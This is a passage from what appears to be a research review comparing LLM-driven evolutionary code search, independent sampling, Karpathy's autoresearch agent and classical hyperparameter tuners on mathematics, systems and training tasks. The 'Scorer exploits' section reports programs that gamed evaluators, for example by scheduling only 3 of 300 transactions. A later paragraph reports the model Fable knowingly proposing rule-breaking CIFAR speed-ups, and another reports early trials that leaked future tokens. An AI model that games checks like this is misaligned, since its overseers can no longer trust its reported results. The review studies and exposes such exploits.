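The uncertainty inequality, where all three methods tied, shows how much the search space can matter. The inequality concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. For even functions where neither $f$ nor $\hat f$ is positive at zero, the product $A(f)A(\hat f)$ can't fall below some constant $C$. Nobody knows $C$ exactly, but every valid function gives an upper bound on it, so the aim is to find a function with a small product.

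AlphaEvolve and the three methods all searched functions of the form

$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2}\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x),$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials called Hermite polynomials. Each of these functions is its own Fourier transform, so a program needs to find only one distance. The requirement that $f(0)=0$ fixes one coefficient, which leaves three numbers to choose. Mathematicians had already reached a bound of 0.3523 with this formula. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered it to 0.3521, probably close to the best the formula allows.

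Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum from four terms to eight and rescaled the polynomials, whose large coefficients had caused numerical errors. Every function in the old search space is also in the new one, because a program can set the extra coefficients to zero. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by a further 0.0039, about 20 times the 0.0002 that search had gained with the old one.

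Changing the formulation can also make every method's results worse. When the circles were limited to a radius of 0.1, slightly less than that of the largest circles in good packings, all three methods stopped at the same total radius of 2.514. None of these systems could have made such a change on its own, because the formulation is fixed by an evaluator that a person writes.

### Agent scaffolds, Kaggle and heuristics

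The same researchers ran three further comparisons in which tokens weren't the main constraint. The first was a search for scaffolds, fixed sequences of language-model calls, that solve competition mathematics problems. Testing a scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, far more than proposing one, so they limited independent sampling to 50 tests. ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 scaffolds. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times, a run of ShinkaEvolve's best scaffold beat a run of the best one from independent sampling 49% of the time. Retesting the most promising fifth of the candidates during the search helped more than changing the search method. With retesting, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well on new problems as a majority vote over ten answers.

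The second comparison used ten machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours and one GPU for each. The baseline was AIDE, a code-evolution system built for such competitions. Sequential sampling, which draws on earlier programs chosen at random, beat AIDE in six competitions. Independent sampling, which starts afresh each time, matched or beat AIDE in only two. AIDE and sequential sampling each did better than the median human entrant in eight competitions, and independent sampling did so in four. Programs almost never ran at the first attempt, so the researchers let the model debug each one until it worked, but independent sampling still did much worse than sequential sampling.

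In the third comparison, the task was to write heuristics, which are fast approximate algorithms for hard optimization problems. Each method generated 50 programs for each of ten problems, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that small edits may be inefficient when only 50 programs are allowed, or that a strictly sequential search may get stuck on a poor approach.

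### What one proposal costs

A proposal in code evolution uses more tokens than an independent sample, because the prompt includes the program under revision and often several others. Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM measured the difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). Using gpt-5-mini, they ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each system on each task, and drew 8,000 independent samples per task. A proposal took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and task, and an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. The mean ratio was 5.7, so a comparison with equal numbers of programs gives evolution nearly six times the tokens.

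Besides Heilbronn and circle packing, the tasks were Cloudcast (sending data between cloud regions cheaply), PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) and ordering database transactions. The table shows how far evolution's best score exceeded that of independent sampling when both used the same number of tokens. The last column shows how much independent sampling with gpt-5-mini gained from the final doubling of its samples.

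| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Evolution's lead, gpt-5-mini | Evolution's lead, another model | Sampling's gain from last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.37% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.00% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 3.63% |
| Transactions | 7.2 | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.44% |
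| PRISM | 4.8 | 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.38% |

With gpt-5-mini and equal numbers of tokens, evolution led independent sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. The other three were all on Heilbronn. With equal numbers of proposals, the lead was within 5% on 11 combinations. Counting tokens instead of proposals lowered the average lead only from 9% to 7%. It gave independent sampling nearly six times as many samples, but these helped very little because its scores had almost stopped rising. Counting proposals therefore explains only a small part of evolution's margin, although Oved and colleagues, who reported these figures, conclude that the margin is often an artifact of it.

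So a small lead in score can correspond to a large difference in sampling budget. If each doubling of samples kept adding 1.37% on Heilbronn, independent sampling would need about 15 more doublings, or more than 30,000 times the budget, to make up a 23% deficit. On transactions, a 4% lead corresponds to nearly 500 times the budget. On Cloudcast, where sampling was still improving, a 5% lead corresponds to only about 2.6 times. These multipliers are very rough because they extrapolate a long way from a single measured doubling. On circle packing, the last doubling brought no measurable gain, so the experiment gives no upper limit on the multiplier.

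These leads probably understate evolution's advantage, because the comparison had to stop when the independent samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens. By then it had used only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, and evolution was still improving.

Evolution's lead over independent sampling also depends on the model. On the three systems tasks, the lead averaged 2% with gpt-5-mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's independent samples may have been worse, leaving more room for improvement, but the experiment doesn't settle the reason.

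A system can use fewer tokens per program by requesting several candidate programs with one prompt, as *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does. If the prompt takes 20,000 tokens and each new program 2,000, five separate requests use 110,000 tokens, while one request for five programs uses 30,000. The disadvantage is that the model can't use the score of one program in the batch when writing the others.

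Developers also have to decide whether to use their budget for one long run or several short ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, found that the best split varied by system and task. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, one system did best with four runs of 196 steps and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. The number of runs also changed how systems ranked. On Cloudcast, the system that came last with one run came first with 40. Papers that report a single run of each system can therefore easily misidentify the best one.

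### Scorer exploits

Oved and colleagues' most dramatic result was false. On the transaction task, the evolutionary system AdaEvolve appeared to score 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator checked schedules for duplicates but not for missing transactions. The program was a *scorer exploit*, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluation without doing the task. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02.

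Three of the five evaluators had weaknesses. On Cloudcast, one program reported a false transfer price, and removing it reduced one system's lead from 8% to 5%. PRISM's basic score would have accepted a program that served 2% of its requests, but a separate check excluded such programs.

Independent sampling can also find an exploit, but a selection loop then copies and refines it. In the worst transaction run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, as did more than a third of all candidates. Larger searches are more likely to find an exploit. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 transaction runs exploited the evaluator to this extreme, yet its expected best score rose from 4,766 with one run to 21,277 with 40. Those two runs also inflate the one-run figure. AdaEvolve ranked first, but if both exploits scored about 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged roughly 3,900, below both rival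 systems.

Researchers usually have to find these flaws by hand. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the need to design an evaluator manually so that a language model can't exploit loopholes in it. Oved and colleagues recommend recording how much of the task each program completed, which would have exposed the transaction exploit without reruns.

### Where evolution kept improving

Independent sampling can also stop improving well short of a good solution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among several services as their signals fade and recover. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Independent prompting gained little after its first few attempts, while evolution kept improving. The researchers then tested the winning programs on 200 new signal patterns,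 using a scale where 0% is the performance of a simple rule with fixed thresholds and 100% is that of a controller that knows the current state of every signal.

| Method | Score on new signal patterns |
|---|---|
| Independent prompting | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the simple rule | 51.0% |
| Rule written by an expert | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 64.9% |

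Evolution from scratch scored twice as high as independent prompting, a difference of about two standard errors. Evolution used longer prompts, so the token budgets weren't equal, though more samples might not have helped independent prompting, which had stalled. Besides the score, the evolution loop gave the model data on how often each service met its target and how often the program changed its allocation, which could indicate what to fix.

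Starting from the simple rule helped a great deal, even though that rule scores 0%. This may be because its code contains the formula linking signal quality to data rate, which the prompt leaves out. Human knowledge also helped after the search, when the researchers read one evolved program and saw that it overestimated the data rate fivefold. Correcting one number raised the program's worst score across the 16 search patterns from 0.32 to 0.73. Evolution had averaged 0.68 on the same measure, even when it started from the best program from an earlier run.

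The O-RAN loop keeps its four best programs as parents, but a simpler loop can also work. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) keep only the best program so far. They sample up to 512 independent edits to it from a language model, switch to the best edited program if it scores at least as well as the current one, and repeat. The selection rule is almost the same as in blind local search, but a language model makes the changes.

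Beck and colleagues compared hill sampling with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program, and gave both methods the same number of responses. Each method's prompt contains a single program, so the difference in cost per proposal should be much smaller than in the systems that Oved and colleagues measured. Hill sampling did better on circle packing and on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. Its best results beat AlphaEvolve's by less than 0.01% on both, which is enough for a mathematical record. On circle packing, it took 14 rounds and under five hours on eight GPUs.

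On the third problem, sums and differences of sets, selection made no difference, and all the methods stopped at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program looked only at integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and contain integers up to the millions. When Beck and colleagues removed the starting program, added a hint about sparse sets, switched to another model and allowed more running time, the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. They changed too much at once to identify the cause, but the result resembles the one on the uncertainty inequality, where the choice of search method mattered much less than the space it searched.

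Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several top programs, adding diverse ones, evolving separate populations and showing the model its program's output. None of these changes beat the simple loop on the minimum overlap problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own additions, which include a diverse archive and exchanges between populations, did help. On packing 26 circles, plain evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. The two results may be compatible, because an archive could reduce the number of evaluations without improving the final result. Hill sampling is designed for simplicity and short running times, and it uses thousands of samples without trying to limit them.

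### When a selection loop pays

In the seven-part design, the cost of each proposal can determine which method is better. A proposer that gets each part right half the time needs an average of 128 independent draws, or 36 changes with a selection loop. If each change costs 5.7 times as much as a fresh draw, the loop costs as much as 207 draws, so independent sampling is cheaper. With eight parts, the two methods cost about the same (256 draws against the equivalent of 248). With ten, the loop costs a third as much (1,024 against 334). A loop is therefore worth its longer prompts when a good solution needs more correct decisions than the model is likely to make in one attempt, and the score rewards each of them. Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn results in much the same way, saying that editing a good program kept producing gains there, while a fresh sample was almost as good on their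 other tasks.

This calculation assumes that tokens are the main expense, as they are when a program runs in seconds. If testing a candidate means training a network for several hours, a few tens of thousands of extra tokens hardly matter. The comparison is then by number of trials, 36 for the loop against 128, and the same holds for searches that use execution feedback to find better training methods. But developers seldom repeat expensive trials, which makes it harder to distinguish a good program from a lucky one in a loop.

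## A language-model agent against classical tuners on one training script

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an AI coding agent edits the training code of a small language model, tests each edit with a five-minute training run, and keeps the edit if the model improves. One GPU can complete nearly 300 runs in a day, which gives classical tuners such as TPE and CMA-ES enough results to use. Researchers could therefore compare the agent with these tuners on the same script.

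### How the loop works

Autoresearch has three main files. The first prepares the data and scores the model, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, which are 630 lines of code according to *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026). In the third, the user tells the agent in plain text what to aim for and what to leave alone.

The tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes the procedure. The agent first runs the unmodified script to get a baseline. Before each edit, it reads the current code and the log of earlier experiments. If the score doesn't improve or the run crashes, the agent restores the previous version. The score is the validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

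Like hill sampling, autoresearch uses the selection rule of blind local search, but a language model proposes each candidate and can change several things at once for a reason.

In one published session, the agent lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in 126 experiments over about 10.5 hours. It kept 23 edits (18%) and discarded 102, and one experiment crashed. The session began by reapplying the best changes from an earlier session, which had reached 0.9773 in 89 experiments, and this inflates both its gain and its share of successful edits. Kahn reports that in a separate two-day run, the agent conducted 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or about 3%.

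Autoresearch keeps any edit that lowers the loss, so some of the edits it keeps probably helped only by chance. A longer learning-rate warm-up and a new random seed each helped in one session but not in another. But much of the improvement was real. The changes from the two-day run also worked on a larger model, cutting the time to train it to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

### Research or tuning?

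Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning and architecture search that large companies had used for years. *AgentHPO* had also already described a language-model agent for tuning. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that can write arbitrary code and learn from its experiments.

The published edits partly support the critics. In the 126-experiment session, the largest gains came from halving the batch size, using nine layers, raising one learning rate, changing a constant in the position encoding, and adding a little weight decay. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents working on the same script lowered the loss from 0.9948 to 0.9777. More than half of that reduction came from halving the batch size, which allows about twice as many weight updates in five minutes on nearly the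 same amount of text. Any tuner could have found this change if batch size had been among its settings.

Other edits did not fit on such a list. Karpathy later told the agent to look for ideas in another open-source project, and it found new connections for the network as well as more tuning changes. That round reduced the larger model's training time to 1.65 hours. An agent could be useful because it chooses values well or because it finds things to change that nobody had listed. To separate these two effects, an experiment has to give the agent and the tuners the same list.

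### Nine methods, 24 hours each

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods of improving the autoresearch training script. It defined a search space of 14 settings, including the depth, the batch sizes, the weight decay and several learning rates. Four methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which replaces the usual surrogate model with a language model's predictions. Two were agents modelled on Karpathy's, one choosing values for the 14 settings and the other rewriting the script freely. The ninth, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

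Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and the researchers repeated each search with three random seeds. The standard language model was Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, but they also tried some methods with stronger models. The starting loss was about 0.991.

| Method | Best loss, average of three seeds | Gain over the start |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing the 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.001 |
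| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.004 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.010 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.013 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.014 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.014 |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.015 |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.017 |

Random search achieved about a quarter of the best hybrid's gain, and TPE achieved more than four fifths of it. Feedback helped much more in this space, where more than half of random designs didn't run, than in the cell-based architecture spaces, where most of them worked.

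The order of the leading methods is much less certain. TPE beat CMA-ES by 0.0017, but the standard deviation of CMA-ES's results across seeds was 0.0036. Three seeds are also too few for a paired rank test to reach statistical significance, because a given method would win on all three by chance one time in eight.

### Crashes and small steps

If a deep network with a large batch needs more memory than the GPU has, the run crashes and returns no score. This happened in 56% of random search's trials and 11% of TPE's. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these failures mattered more than exploring a wide range of designs.

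But the crashes can't explain the whole ranking, because they seem to have used little of the budget. With the smallest Qwen model, the two versions of LLAMBO crashed on about 60% of their trials, but they fitted more than 600 trials into the 24 hours and completed over 240. An agent with far fewer crashes completed about 284. Random search therefore probably finished nearly as many runs as TPE. Its bigger problem was presumably that it scattered its runs across the whole space, while TPE could concentrate on regions that had already given good results.

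The agent that chose the 14 settings had the opposite problem. With the smallest model, only 16% of its trials crashed, but its best loss was 0.9908, barely better than the starting script's. Ferreira and colleagues rescaled each of the 13 numerical settings to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the agent's consecutive designs. The average was 0.06, compared with about 1.4 for two random designs, so the agent searched only a tiny part of the space in more than 300 trials.

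Ferreira and colleagues observe that language models have trouble tracking the state of a search. CMA-ES updates its centre, step size and covariance matrix during a search, but a language model's weights don't change. At each trial the model has to infer again, from a list of settings and scores, which directions have helped and how far to move.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of local search in a simpler test. Language models were given ten random points on a surface with their scores and asked for the next ones. Their next proposal was always close to the best point so far, even when the prompt told them to act as Bayesian optimizers. In searches of 50 trials, this greedy approach beat CMA-ES on an average of 82 of 100 two-dimensional functions with many local minima, but CMA-ES won on 35 of 48 problems in a standard five-dimensional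 set. The models had no information about what they were optimizing, so they couldn't use any knowledge of the subject. Ferreira's agent had the information that it was training a transformer, but evidently still stayed near its starting point.

### Sharing the optimizer's state

Centaur gives the language model a summary of the search, which the model would otherwise have to work out for itself. CMA-ES proposes a design for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives CMA-ES's current centre, step size and covariance matrix, along with the five best designs and the last 20 trials. It can then replace the proposal with its own, and CMA-ES updates on the result either way.

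In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and a batch of 133,143 tokens. The language model switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and rounded the batch to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. It also raised a learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. These changes produced the best loss in that search so far. CMA-ES works only with numbers, so it has no basis for favoring a power of two or a less demanding attention pattern until it has tried them.

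Such overrides weren't more successful than CMA-ES's own proposals. In the search that included this example, the language model made 88 of the 275 proposals and produced 6 of the 24 improvements, a success rate of 7% compared with 10% for the rest. The model could still have helped by finding regions that CMA-ES then refined. Centaur with Qwen varied less between seeds than CMA-ES alone, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 instead of 0.0036.

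Ferreira and colleagues also varied the share of trials given to the language model. Between 10% and 50%, the average loss stayed between 0.9744 and 0.9768 with no clear trend, always better than CMA-ES alone. At 80%, the loss rose to 0.9849 with the smallest Qwen model and 0.9902 with the 27-billion-parameter one, about as bad as the agent alone. Giving the language model up to half of the trials therefore seems to help CMA-ES, at least on this script. Giving the same trials to TPE, or to random changes, would show how much of the improvement comes from the model's knowledge of transformers.

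According to the paper's abstract, a model with 0.8 billion parameters is enough for Centaur to outperform every classical method. With that model, Centaur averaged 0.9766, only 0.0002 better than TPE, a margin far too small to support a ranking. With Claude Opus 4.6, the lead was 0.0029.

### Larger and newer models

In the fixed search space, a larger Qwen model made almost no difference. The agent's loss was 0.9908 with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.9904 with 27 billion, and Centaur did about equally well with both. The choice of model mattered more for code editing, where the share of failed runs fell from 19% with the smaller Qwen to 12% with the larger one and 5% with Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller commercial model, broke the script in about nine runs out of ten. But reliable code didn't guarantee a lower loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in only 3% of runs and still ended at 0.9826,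 no better than the larger Qwen.

In May 2026 Ferreira and colleagues published further runs with three Claude models. They used eight seeds for TPE and for Centaur with Opus 4.6, and five for the other combinations in the table.

| Method | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing the 14 settings | 0.9757 | 0.9752 | 0.9764 |
| Agent editing code | 0.9753 | 0.9790 | 0.9800 |
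| Centaur | 0.9738 | 0.9764 | 0.9780 |

TPE averaged 0.9755 and CMA-ES 0.9774. The agent restricted to the 14 settings came within 0.001 of TPE with each of the three models, whereas with Qwen it had finished behind random search. So model quality does matter in the fixed space, though increasing model size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters was not enough to show it. Letting these models edit the code brought no clear benefit, and two of the three did worse.

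Centaur with Opus 4.6 still has the lowest average loss, but the evidence for hybrids in general has weakened. Averaged over the three Claude models, Centaur's loss was 0.9761, slightly worse than the fixed-space agent's 0.9758. With Opus 4.6, Centaur's lead over TPE has a one-sided p-value of 0.055, but this was the best of nine combinations. If none of the nine were better than TPE and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result that strong. The differences among TPE, frontier agents and hybrids are now small enough to be noise, though all of them still have a much lower loss than random search's original 0.9873.

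The experiments may also understate what agents can do. Each proposal came from a single prompt, without tools or access to papers, and the newer Claude models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the 24-hour budget counts only training time, which favours the language models. Having a frontier model rewrite a 630-line script could cost about as much as five minutes of GPU time, so the same money could pay for roughly twice as many TPE trials.

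### Five trials instead of 300

The agents did much better against classical tuners in *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 tasks from public research code. Each task starts with a run of a reference configuration. The agent or tuner then has five more runs, each with about a tenth of the original training budget. A score of 0 means the last run matched the reference configuration, and 1 means it reached the result reported for the original code.

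| Method | Average score | Tasks where the last run beat the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60% |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 46% |
| Random search | −0.034 | 49% |
| TPE | −0.113 | 40% |

Sonnet 4.6 ranked first here, although it had been slightly behind TPE on the autoresearch script. The small number of trials probably explains much of the reversal. With only five, TPE had hardly begun to use its model, whereas a language model can make a sensible first guess from what it learned in training. Sonnet 4.6 also received a description of the task and the full training logs, while the tuners received only settings and scores.

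The scoring rule makes the gap look larger than it would be in practice. Huai and colleagues scored the last of the five runs, whereas a developer would keep the best configuration. Scoring the last run penalises random search, whose fifth draw is no better on average than its first, and any tuner that uses a late trial to explore. Random search's last draw beat the reference on 49% of tasks, so the best of its five draws would presumably have done so on many more. The commercial models also had only one run per task, and they may have seen good settings for these public repositories during training. Ferreira and colleagues took their own trial logs off the web to prevent future models from learning the answers from them.

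To separate knowledge from feedback, Huai and colleagues ran a benchmark experiment in which they hid the results of the five runs from Qwen3-32B. Its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. Random search scored −0.034, so Qwen lost about half of its lead over random search without feedback. The other half came from the initial run, the task description and what the model already knew. Language models can evidently use feedback over five trials, even if they make poor use of a history of several hundred.

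### Combining agents and tuners differently

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sara, a system that reverses Centaur's division of labour by putting the agent in charge and giving it a Bayesian optimizer as a tool. Before each trial, the agent can ask the optimizer for a proposal and accept, adjust or reject it. It can also narrow the range of a setting or change the acquisition rule partway through. Sara matched standard Bayesian optimization when it had no prior knowledge of the problem and beat it when it had useful information in words. The paper also reports substantially better results than Centaur's. Giving a language model most of the control had ruined Centaur's performance, so Sara may work because its agent has access to a fitted model at every step.

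Another approach has the language model write the structure of a program and the tuner set its numerical constants. In *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026), a language model writes optimization algorithms for hidden two-dimensional functions, and CMA-ES tunes each algorithm's constants before the search evaluates it. This keeps the search from discarding a good algorithm that diverges only because its step size is bad. The tuning lowered the final error, in some cases by many orders of magnitude. Autoresearch can have the same problem when a new kind of layer needs a different learning rate.

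Code search can also go well beyond the 14 settings. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) compares a model-guided code search with Karpathy's original loop on the same script and kind of GPU. Both started from a loss of 1.0069. The original loop stopped improving at about 0.9767 after about 255 runs, almost exactly where TPE had finished in Ferreira's experiment. The new search reached 0.9342, a gain 2.4 times as large. Comparisons between experiments are rough because hardware affects how much text the model can process in five minutes; on a newer GPU, the new search reached 0.9023. Still, the result suggests that TPE and the first agents were limited by what they searched or how they searched it, rather than by the script.

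A newer model has made progress on another heavily optimized script, which trains an image classifier on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each used 100 million tokens and couldn't beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable, a later Anthropic model, cut it to 1.828 seconds by training on downsampled images. Fable also proposed several faster solutions that broke the intended rules, in some cases knowingly, and people had to regrade its work to find out how much of the speed-up was real.

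## Agents that run machine learning experiments: what feedback and search strategy add

Agents that do machine learning research usually have to train a network to test each idea, so experiments take up most of their budget. Several teams have kept the language model fixed and varied either how much of the earlier results it is given or how the search picks a program to build on. Providing earlier results usually helped a good deal. The choice of search strategy mattered less, and a reliable score sometimes mattered more than either.

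### Testing ideas in bulk

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes research ideas in plain language and returns their scores. A language model writes ten versions of the code change for each idea. If a version doesn't fit the existing code, the model can revise it up to twice, and the system submits the first version that fits. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker runs the experiment.

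They tested it on two tasks. The pre-training task uses a script from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. During the search, each idea got 25 minutes of training on eight GPUs, and a lower final loss meant a higher score. The post-training script uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. The score is the model's highest validation accuracy during training. In early trials, models repeatedly changed the attention mechanism in ways that leaked future tokens, so the team locked the evaluation settings and made each trained model predict one token at a time.

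The search begins with a batch of independent ideas, 80 for pre-training and 50 for post-training. In the next batch, half of the prompts contain earlier ideas that beat the original script, with instructions to propose variants that combine their strengths. The other half contain randomly chosen earlier ideas, with instructions to propose something completely different. The search runs for ten batches in all, with a rising share of variants.

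| Task | Original script | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, time to the target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Post-training, validation accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

On pre-training, the search made the script 1.8 times faster, but the best human entry was nine times faster still. The post-training comparison is with students on a Stanford course, who were given the same script and training time for an assignment. The search's lead of 0.6 points could easily be luck, because its score is the highest of hundreds of noisy ones. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data.

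### How much the earlier results helped

To measure the value of feedback, Si and colleagues compared the search with independent sampling on the pre-training task, using GPT-5 to propose ideas in both. The two were about equal after 80 ideas, but the search was clearly ahead at 160 and 240. The gap in loss was at most about 0.085, because the original script scored 3.255 and the search's best idea scored 3.170. The comparison covers only one model and one task. It also doesn't separate the benefit of selecting good ideas from the benefit of seeing any earlier ideas. Seeing any earlier ideas had closed some of the gaps in Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical problems.

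Independent sampling alone can achieve much of the improvement that a search makes. The best of 50 independent ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised post-training accuracy from 48.0% to 60.4%, more than half of the search's eventual gain. On pre-training, the best of 50 ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the loss by only 0.018, while its search of 800 ideas lowered it by 0.114. Of the three models, only Opus kept improving as the search continued. GPT-5 and Sonnet levelled off early, and Sonnet found its best post-training result in the third batch.

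Si and colleagues also had a language model sort the ideas into tuning ideas, which only change existing settings, and algorithmic ideas, which need new code.

| Task and model | Share of ideas that were tuning | Best tuning idea | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy), GPT-5 | 5% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Post-training, Opus 4.5 | 4% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Post-training, Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
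| Pre-training (loss), GPT-5 | 15% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Pre-training, Opus 4.5 | 9% | 3.147 | 3.141 |
| Pre-training, Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 3.208 | 3.208 |

Algorithmic ideas produced the best result in four of the six searches, but they were also far more numerous in those four, which gave them more chances to do so. On pre-training they were worse on average. GPT-5's algorithmic ideas had a mean loss of 3.89, compared with 3.25 for its tuning ideas.

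The best post-training result came from tuning. Sonnet found that a simpler training objective worked better than GRPO's in this setup, then adjusted the other settings around it. This needed no new code, so a classical tuner could have found it too, provided the choice of objective was one of the settings it could search. Sonnet needed at most 150 ideas. Si and colleagues didn't run a random search over the same settings, so nobody knows how many draws one would have needed.

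### Training the proposer to have better ideas

Si and colleagues also tried training the model that proposes ideas, whose weights stay fixed during a search. They trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning, where the reward for each idea was its experimental score, or zero if the idea failed to run. On the post-training task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the best score in each round did not improve.

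The model had learned to propose simpler ideas that were less likely to crash. Ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often, presumably because they were more complicated, and the model's reasoning became much shorter. On pre-training, 51 of the first 128 ideas used one of two simple changes (a different normalization layer, or averaging the weights from several points in training). By the end, 119 of 128 did.

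Training can raise the average score of a model's ideas while making the best one worse. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 128 ideas is expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose training raises the mean by one point but cuts the standard deviation from two points to one. The expected score of the best idea then falls by 1.6 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the average, but a researcher who can test many ideas and keep one needs the best. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising repetition and showing the model earlier ideas, without clear gains.

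### Six strategies with the same model

Published research agents differ in their language models, prompts and code editors as well as in their search strategies. Even the choice of model to implement ideas can matter a lot. When Sonnet implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% ran successfully, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. To reduce these differences, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each agent had 100 experiments to improve an established method on each of 18 tasks, such as learning from few labels or protecting the privacy of training data. Zou and colleagues repeated every search three times.

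The score is the improvement on held-out test data as a fraction of the metric's full range. For three tasks whose metric has no worst value, it is the fraction of the original error that the agent removed. The table's last column leaves out one privacy task and one continual-learning task, for reasons explained after it.

| Agent | How it searches | Average, 18 tasks | Average, 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
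| AI Scientist v2 | Expands the best program in a tree, with a written journal of results | 0.193 | 0.165 |
| Autoresearch | Edits the current best program and keeps only improvements | 0.192 | 0.157 |
| AIDE | Improves the best program in a tree, sometimes repairs a broken one | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several separate populations | 0.151 | 0.157 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Lists its ideas in advance and works through them one by one | 0.132 | 0.145 |
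| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search, which also favours branches it has rarely tried | 0.132 | 0.143 |

Autoresearch, the simplest strategy, almost tied with the most complicated one. Their order isn't meaningful, because removing the machine unlearning task would reverse it. Autoresearch had larger leads over OpenEvolve and AI Scientist v1, but two tasks account for all of the first lead and most of the second. Autoresearch scored 0.575 on the privacy task and 0.375 on the continual-learning task, while OpenEvolve scored 0.032 and 0.164. A ranking that depends on two of 18 tasks may not hold on other tasks, although dropping tasks after seeing the results isn't a fair test.

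AI Scientist v1 comes closest to independent sampling, because none of its ideas depends on the outcome of another. Its low score is some evidence that feedback between ideas helps, but AIRA had such feedback and did no better.

### When a hill-climber gets stuck

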